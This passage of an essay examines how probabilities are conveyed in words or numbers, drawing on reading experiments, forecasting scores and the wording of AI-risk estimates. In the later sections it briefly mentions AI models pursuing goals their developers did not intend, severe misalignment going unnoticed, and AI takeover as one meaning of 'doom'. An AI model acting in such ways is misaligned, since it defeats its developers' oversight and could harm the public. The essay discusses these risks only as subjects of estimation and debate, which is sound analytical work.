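| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

Half of the people in the word group had seen a version of the scale without numbers, and the table excludes them from its count of estimates inside the range. Their best estimates were not significantly worse than those of people who saw the full scale. Putting the numbers in the sentence therefore helped readers a lot more than showing them the same numbers in a definition a minute earlier, which made little difference.

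So many people answered 50% that the median reading of "unlikely" was almost the same as that of "likely". Mandel and Irwin point out that 50% can be a way of saying "I don't know". About 11% of the word group gave 50% as their best, lowest and highest estimates, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. Mandel and Irwin suspect that some people can't turn a probability word into a number at all, and they found no sign that these people were worse at arithmetic.

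Another possible explanation is that some people in the word group just repeated the word "half" from the forecast, which said that *half* of the civilians would survive or die and gave that group no other quantity. Participants distinguished "unlikely" from "likely" easily when Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, asked 149 people in the UK to translate them into percentages. The medians were 25% and 70%. When Mandel and Irwin removed the answers around 50%, the medians moved into NATO's ranges, but the word group still agreed with the scale less often than the other groups. So numbers do have an advantage, though the gap between 40% and 69% may exaggerate it.

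Almost a third of the people shown a range gave a best estimate outside it. Some of this must be carelessness or trouble with the sliders, since about 19% of all participants, across all formats, gave a best estimate outside their own lowest and highest figures. The task was also close to copying, since someone who reads "60% to 90%" and answers 75% has noticed the range but may not have thought about what it means for the civilians.

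Mandel and Irwin conclude that organisations can drop the words. A tie could also mean that the words do no harm, so their case rests partly on other arguments. One is that a reader who sees "likely (60 to 90%)" may take the numbers as the analyst's own range for this event, when they only define the word. Without the scale, an analyst who thinks the chance is between 65 and 70% could say so.

They also cite a 2016 study by Knapp and colleagues of the side effects of a cancer treatment. People who read a word with a number, such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10", overestimated the risk far more than people who read the number alone. The health studies reviewed by Andreadis and colleagues found that "common" usually suggests a much higher figure than 10%, so the word conflicted with the number. "Likely" and "60 to 90%" don't conflict, which may be why the dual format had no disadvantage in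 Mandel and Irwin's experiment.

### The dispute over defined scales

In 2019, Lewis and other climate scientists recommended a scale of probability words with defined numerical ranges for studies of how much climate change contributed to particular extreme events. Mandel, Wallsten and Budescu (2021) objected in *Numerically Bounded Linguistic Probability Schemes Are Unlikely to Communicate Uncertainty Effectively* that such scales communicate uncertainty ineffectively. They added that anyone who still wants one should use evidence to match its definitions as closely as possible to how users understand the words. Mandel and Irwin cite this critique to support using numbers without words.

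Budescu co-wrote the 2021 critique after years of trying to improve the IPCC's scale. In 2009 he and his co-authors favoured printing numbers beside the words. In 2016 he advised the IPCC to keep its seven terms, redraw their ranges to match public usage without overlaps, and print a range at every use. Under his proposal, IPCC authors with good evidence could narrow the default range, for example from 60 to 85% to "likely (65 to 75%)". A scale built on readers' usage is still an option in the 2021 critique, but only as a second best.

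It is fair to call numerical ranges "ineffective" when they appear in a table at the back of a report, but the word seems too strong when the range is in the sentence itself. When Wintle and colleagues put the ranges in brackets with the American scale, 82% of best estimates were correct.

In *Reply to Comment by Mandel et al* (King, Perkins‐Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2021), Lewis and her colleagues answered the main criticisms. They hoped the exchange would prompt more thought about how to communicate such findings.

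People often defend defined scales by arguing that many readers can't handle numbers. Mandel and Irwin, who attribute this argument to Lewis's group among others, reply that less numerate people also agreed less with NATO's scale. But that correlation pools all three formats, so it shows that these readers did worse in general without showing which format suits them best.

### Why institutions keep the words

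People tend to prefer words when they state a probability and numbers when they are told one, as in the survey that Jaffe-Katz and colleagues cite. Institutions state probabilities too, and Mandel and Irwin mention a study of the US National Weather Service's tweets in which 99.9% of the probability forecasts used words.

Words come more easily than numbers, and a forecaster who says "likely" is also harder to prove wrong than one who says 80%. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (2022), list keeping one's credibility after a mistake among the uses of vague language. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, also gives less self-serving reasons. A doctor may soften bad news by saying that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when she thinks it probably is. Numbers can also make a judgement look more scientific than it is, and listeners want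 them less when the probability is only roughly known.

These preferences can change with the stakes and with practice. Dhami and Mandel report that doctors' preference for words weakens when a drug's side effects are more severe. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that printed numbers out of ten beside its words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first but got used to it. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* tells staff to publish the number when experts have put one on their uncertainty, and not to convert it into a word. It recommends "90% certain" over "90% probable", to make clear that the figure is a judgement, not a measured frequency.

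### Analysts and forecasters as readers

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, while many of the reports are written for officials. The few recent studies of professionals don't suggest that training solves the problem.

In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2022) studied 41 intelligence analysts as well as non-experts. The analysts were about evenly split between preferring words and preferring numbers, while most non-experts preferred numbers. Most people in both groups found numbers more informative. When other tasks separated the question about the best estimate from those about its limits, about a quarter of the analysts and over half of the non-experts gave inconsistent figures for "likely" and "unlikely".

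Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets on English probability terms, mostly from the British scale. The median answer for "likely" was 70%, close to the middle of the British range. For "remote chance", which the British scale places at 1 to 5%, the median was 30% and individual answers ran from 5 to 65%. Some participants may have noticed "chance" but missed how small a chance "remote" implies, since English was not their first language, but NATO has many readers in the same position. The study compared words with lines of different darkness and thickness, so it doesn't show whether printed numbers would have helped.

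A Scottish study of avalanche warnings, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, gives reason for some caution about all these figures. When asked for a frequency, 53% of the professional forecasters and 54% of the users took "likely" to mean 50% or less. Of the users who gave a percentage chance instead, only 18% did. Reagan and colleagues found that the form of the question hardly mattered, but they did not ask about rare and dangerous events.

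### Whether agreement leads to better decisions

Readers who agree with a definition don't necessarily make better decisions. Bodenberger and Thommes tested decisions directly, with 200 people and real money. Each participant drew lottery tickets that paid £2 or nothing, and learned the chance of winning either in the IPCC's words, such as "likely", or as a single number, such as 75%. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket. The computer made a random offer and bought the ticket if the offer was higher than that price, so participants had an incentive to state that price honestly.

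People asked less for their tickets when medium and high chances were described in words rather than numbers. Bodenberger and Thommes then compared the number group only with people who had translated the word almost as intended. They still asked 14 pence less for a ticket that was "about as likely as not" to win than the number group asked at 50%, and 23 pence less for "likely" than the number group asked at 75%. The proposed explanation is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown odds. Someone who guesses that "likely" means 75% can't be sure the guess is right, so they may accept less to get rid of the ticket.

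The lower price was sometimes the more accurate one. A ticket with a 75% chance of winning pays 150 pence on average. Before any matching, the number group asked 154 pence for it and the word group asked 140, so the number group's price was closer. A ticket with a 50% chance pays 100 pence on average, and the word group's price of 109 pence was closer than the number group's 120. Both groups also asked about 75 pence for a ticket with a 1% chance, which pays 2 pence on average, so many of them valued bets poorly even when they were given the exact probability.

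## Forecasting records and the case for numbers, including on AI risk

In the lottery experiment, Bodenberger and Thommes had set each ticket's chance of winning, so they could tell whose price was closer to the truth. Nobody sets the chance of a coup, so people can only judge a forecast of one by waiting to see what happens. The main argument for numeric credences is that people can score them against outcomes.

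The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster believes that a ceasefire has a 95% chance of holding, and suppose she is right about that. She writes "likely", and her reader takes this to mean 75%. If the ceasefire holds, her own number scores 0.05² = 0.0025 and the reader's scores 0.25² = 0.0625. If it fails, the scores are 0.9025 and 0.5625. Weighting each score by its chance gives the expected scores:

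- Her 95%: 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475
- The reader's 75%: 0.95 × 0.0625 + 0.05 × 0.5625 = 0.0875

In general, if an event has probability p and someone states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second, here 0.20² = 0.04, is what the misreading adds. A reader who takes a forecast to be closer to 50% than the forecaster meant doesn't always score worse, though. If the ceasefires that this forecaster rates at 95% hold only 80% of the time, her number has an expected score of 0.1825 and the reader's has 0.1625, because the misreading offsets her overconfidence.

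People can also combine numbers, whereas there is no obvious way to combine "likely" and "a fair chance". The Good Judgment Project, a research team, won a US government forecasting tournament by pooling many people's probabilities, giving more weight to those with better records, and then moving the result further from 50%.

A number also helps someone decide whether to act. If a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £20 million, it is worth paying for when the chance of the loss is above 5%. If a report calls the loss "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, the reader can't tell whether to pay, because the term covers 0 to 10%. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts how vague wording misled President Kennedy in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of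 success, but wrote to him that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean favourable odds.

### What rounding costs

None of this helps if the extra detail is noise. Friedman and colleagues quote an intelligence textbook in which Lowenthal asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. They tested whether such distinctions carry information, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made for the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

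All the forecasts were numbers. Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins, rounded each forecast to the middle of its bin, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. Two bins represented phrases like "we judge", which tell a reader only that the analyst thinks a claim is more likely true than false. Three bins represented low, moderate and high confidence, so every forecast in the top third became 83.3%. Seven bins represented a scale of probability words. For these, the researchers tried both equal bins and the official American intelligence scale, which has narrow bins at the two ends.

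| Forecasters | Official scale (7 bins) | 7 equal bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The figures are average increases in the Brier score. Superforecasters, the top 2% of each year's participants, lost by far the most, but their percentages exaggerate the loss because their scores were so low to begin with. Someone who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. With seven equal bins, the 2% becomes about 7%, which scores 0.0051, roughly thirteen times as much, though both forecasts were very good. The superforecasters' median loss was 10.2% with seven equal bins and 1.7% with the official scale.

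Most forecasters, then, lose almost no accuracy by using a good seven-term scale, as long as the reader takes every term to mean exactly the middle of its official range. Real readers don't do this, and the rounding test leaves out the resulting loss. In the ceasefire example, the problem was how the reader understood the term, not the size of the bin. This evidence alone makes a strong case against vague phrases like "we judge", but the case against a defined scale rests mostly on the reading experiments.

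Friedman and colleagues also examined which forecasters could make fine distinctions between probabilities. The average superforecaster could use about 11 probability bins before further detail stopped improving the score. Education and numeracy hardly mattered once the researchers accounted for general forecasting skill, but people who had an hour of probability training, or who worked in teams, did better. These findings undercut the idea that only mathematically minded analysts should give numbers.

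The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and every question was clear enough for a judge to settle. The results may not carry over to events decades away.

### Scoring forecasts about AI

In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, by 2030. It is hard to say what outcome would prove "a significant chance" wrong. That August he joined a forecasting panel and gave numerical forecasts. In October 2026 he scored them, along with other people's, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), and found that most of the forecasters had underestimated AI progress.

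Todd predicted that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed that by July. The Brier score doesn't apply to these forecasts because they are of quantities, but Todd also gave AI a 7% chance of solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. He now writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, his Brier score for that forecast is 0.93², or about 0.86, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

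The misses are less damning than they look in a list, because they share a cause. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, and he often forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. One wrong guess about the trend could spoil several forecasts. Forecasters also did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the actual result was 40.7%. However, the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low.

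Todd could learn from his wrong forecasts because he had made them in numbers. He traced his errors to the trend he used and to a misunderstanding of how benchmark scores grow, and says his forecasts improved once he had corrected both. If he had predicted only "substantial progress in mathematics", he would have been right and would not have discovered either mistake.

### How people word the risk from AI

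Forecasts of AI catastrophe vary far more than forecasts of test scores. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical about the risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the sceptics initially gave a median probability of 0.10% to an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned group gave 25%. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

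The IPCC's "unlikely" covers all four numbers, so a reader who saw only that word could not tell a sceptic from someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in four. An author who followed the IPCC's advice to choose the most informative term would call 0.1% "exceptionally unlikely" instead.

AI companies often express these judgements in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two models released on 1 September rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) as "low rather than very low". The company had become less certain after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Readers can tell that the estimate rose, but not whether it rose from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 1% to 5%.

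Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the fuller argument. The headings of its main claims use "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "very unlikely" and "low" without numbers. The report defines its terms on page 22, but if readers treat that section as they treated the IPCC's table, few will turn back to it when they meet "very unlikely" on page 39. "Low" differs from the other terms because Anthropic applies it to expected harm, which depends on an outcome's severity as well as its probability.

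The claim on page 39 is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It is supported by two arguments that this is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely", each on different grounds. Whether these add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent the grounds are. To use invented figures, each argument alone might move someone from an even chance to 20% for "unlikely" or 35% for "somewhat unlikely". As odds, these are 0.25 and about 0.54. If the arguments are independent, multiplying the four odds gives about 0.018, a probability of just under 2%. If they all draw on much the same evidence, the answer could stay near 20%. If the report gave numbers, a critic could ask whether the arguments were independent or relied on the same evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in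 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the internal report to work from, so its wording mattered to them too.

In 2024 one writer proposed that AI safety researchers adopt the IPCC's terms, especially when writing for the public. Its main attractions are that different fields would use the same words in the same way, and that the IPCC has used its scale for decades on an equally contentious topic. But readers still misunderstand the terms after all that time. The scale is also a poor fit for AI risk. Many of the disputed estimates are below 33%, where every IPCC term draws attention to the event not happening, and the lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers both 1% and one in a million. The writer conceded that such extreme estimates probably need numbers, and also suggested putting the range in brackets after each term.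 That dual format is much better, mostly because it includes the numbers.

### False authority

Some critics would rather have no numbers at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe estimates of extinction risk from AI as "feelings dressed up as numbers". People trust numbers because most published probabilities come from a method, such as an insurer's record of past accidents or a physical model of asteroid impacts. Nothing like human extinction by AI has happened before, and there is no accepted theory for calculating its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts as an academic exercise but object when governments use them to justify costly restrictions, because they think a government owes the public a reason as well as a number.

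Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster estimates small risks accurately, because exaggerating those risks barely changes the forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who knows it too but never goes below 1%. When the true probability is below 1%, forecasting 1% worsens the expected Brier score by at most 0.01², or 0.0001, and most questions aren't about such rare events. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart by Brier score.

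That figure depends on the two forecasters answering different questions, mostly about ordinary events, so luck hides the difference between them. Questions about rare events would expose the second forecaster much sooner. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, the chance that none of them happened would be about 5%. But no events resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough for the result to mean much for forecasts of one.

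Defenders of numbers reply that people make claims about the future whether or not they quantify them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is "likely" to increase existential risk, and a reader may fairly ask how likely, and by how much. Numbers also let readers follow a changing judgement. On 28 January 2022 President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the probability at 34% in mid-December, 45% on the day Biden spoke and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. This is a good argument for numbers in general, but the invasion question was settled within months, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of that kind.

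Numbers also make contradictions easier to spot. One reply to their essay describes an imaginary person who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise this to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The person gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand risk after it is already one in 100,000, ten times the person's overall estimate. The mistake was presumably accidental, and it would have been hard to spot if the person had said "negligible", "very unlikely" and "a small chance".

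Numbers can be consistent and still be wrong, and people misread them too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that figure is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist. How a question is asked can matter even more than who reads the answer. In a 2023 survey, respondents gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 5% when they answered in percentages, and one about 750,000 times smaller when they answered as "1 in X". At least some of them had no stable number to report.

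### Which doom?

"P(doom)" is informal shorthand for someone's probability that AI will lead to disaster. People use "doom" to mean human extinction, an AI takeover that leaves people alive, or the loss of most of what could make the future valuable. A P(doom) figure therefore gives a clear probability for a vaguely defined event, whereas the usual problem with "likely" is that the probability itself is vague.

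Rosenberg and colleagues defined "existential catastrophe" exactly for their participants, as extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. They also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being. Changing the event and the deadline raised the concerned group's median to 40% and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 30%. The sceptics' median rose by a factor of 250, as large as the original gap between the two groups.

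Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI extinction for decades, objects to the term "p(doom)" even when the event is clearly defined. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he complains that the number leaves out what people do about the risk, that people with the same number can see the world very differently, and that most people lack the calibration training to give a meaningful one. He thinks the number works socially like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

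To illustrate his first two complaints, suppose two people both say 20%. One thinks there is a 25% chance that anyone builds superintelligent AI this century, and an 80% chance of disaster if they do. The other thinks someone will certainly build it, with a 20% chance of disaster. A ban that worked would remove the whole risk in both cases, but a safety technique that only helped once such an AI existed would face an 80% chance of disaster in the first case and 20% in the second. Stating the two parts separately makes this difference clear, but it requires more numbers. One commenter noted that Yudkowsky's own question also depends on probability, because a policy might reduce the chance of extinction to 10% or to 1%, and he doesn't say which counts as preventing it.

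### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

A probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Judging by the sides you have seen, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. Your *belief* in a star, the share of the evidence that supports it, is 1/6, because you know of only one star among six sides. The *plausibility* of a star, the share that the evidence doesn't rule out, is 4/6, because you know that only two sides are blank. The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, is your ignorance.

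Lohn proposes that experts on AI risk report three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), their certainty that there won't be (N), and their ignorance (I). Belief in a catastrophe is C, its plausibility is 1 − N, and he calculates its probability as C / (C + N). Very different states of knowledge can therefore give the same probability, such as 25%.

| C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
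| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The first expert has all the relevant information and thinks the outcome depends on chance, with a one-in-four probability of catastrophe. The second knows almost nothing and can rule out very little. A policymaker would want to know which expert was speaking, because the second might change her mind completely after a year of research.

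But the second 25% depends on Lohn's formula, which sets ignorance aside and compares the two small amounts of evidence that remain. Another natural rule splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes and gives the same expert a probability of about 50%. Combining experts' judgements adds further choices. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and the rest of each expert's judgement is ignorance, Lohn's combined belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined belief is about 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules he applies. He acknowledges that the methods can produce strange and varied results, and that experts may be less accurate with belief and plausibility than with probability because they have had less practice.

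Lohn counts it as an advantage that "belief" and "plausibility" are everyday words, but the IPCC's experience suggests it is a disadvantage. Readers bring their own meanings to familiar words, and many would surely read "99.7% plausible" as "almost certain to happen", when it means that hardly any evidence rules the event out. His practical advice is safer because it doesn't need the technical terms. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against.

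### What a range can fix

An expert could convey much of this with a range. The first expert in the table would say 25%, and the second might say "anywhere from 0.1 to 99.7%". Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always limits on a probability, particularly after someone has combined conflicting opinions. But when a range expresses one person's judgement, a wide one clearly shows how little that person knows. A range also reduces the risk of false precision, because few people will mistake "5 to 40%" for a measurement.

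A range can still give a forecast false authority, because it can look like the margin of error in an opinion poll when it is only the forecaster's guess about how far off the first guess might be. Readers also can't tell from a range which event it describes or what the forecaster assumes governments will do. Ranges are also harder to score than single numbers. Someone who says "1 to 90%" can hardly be wrong, so a forecaster who wants a track record still has to give a best estimate inside the range.

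How much the width of a range matters depends on the decision. One sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both are far too high. Someone with that threshold can act on "1 to 25%" but not on "unlikely", which could also mean one in a million.
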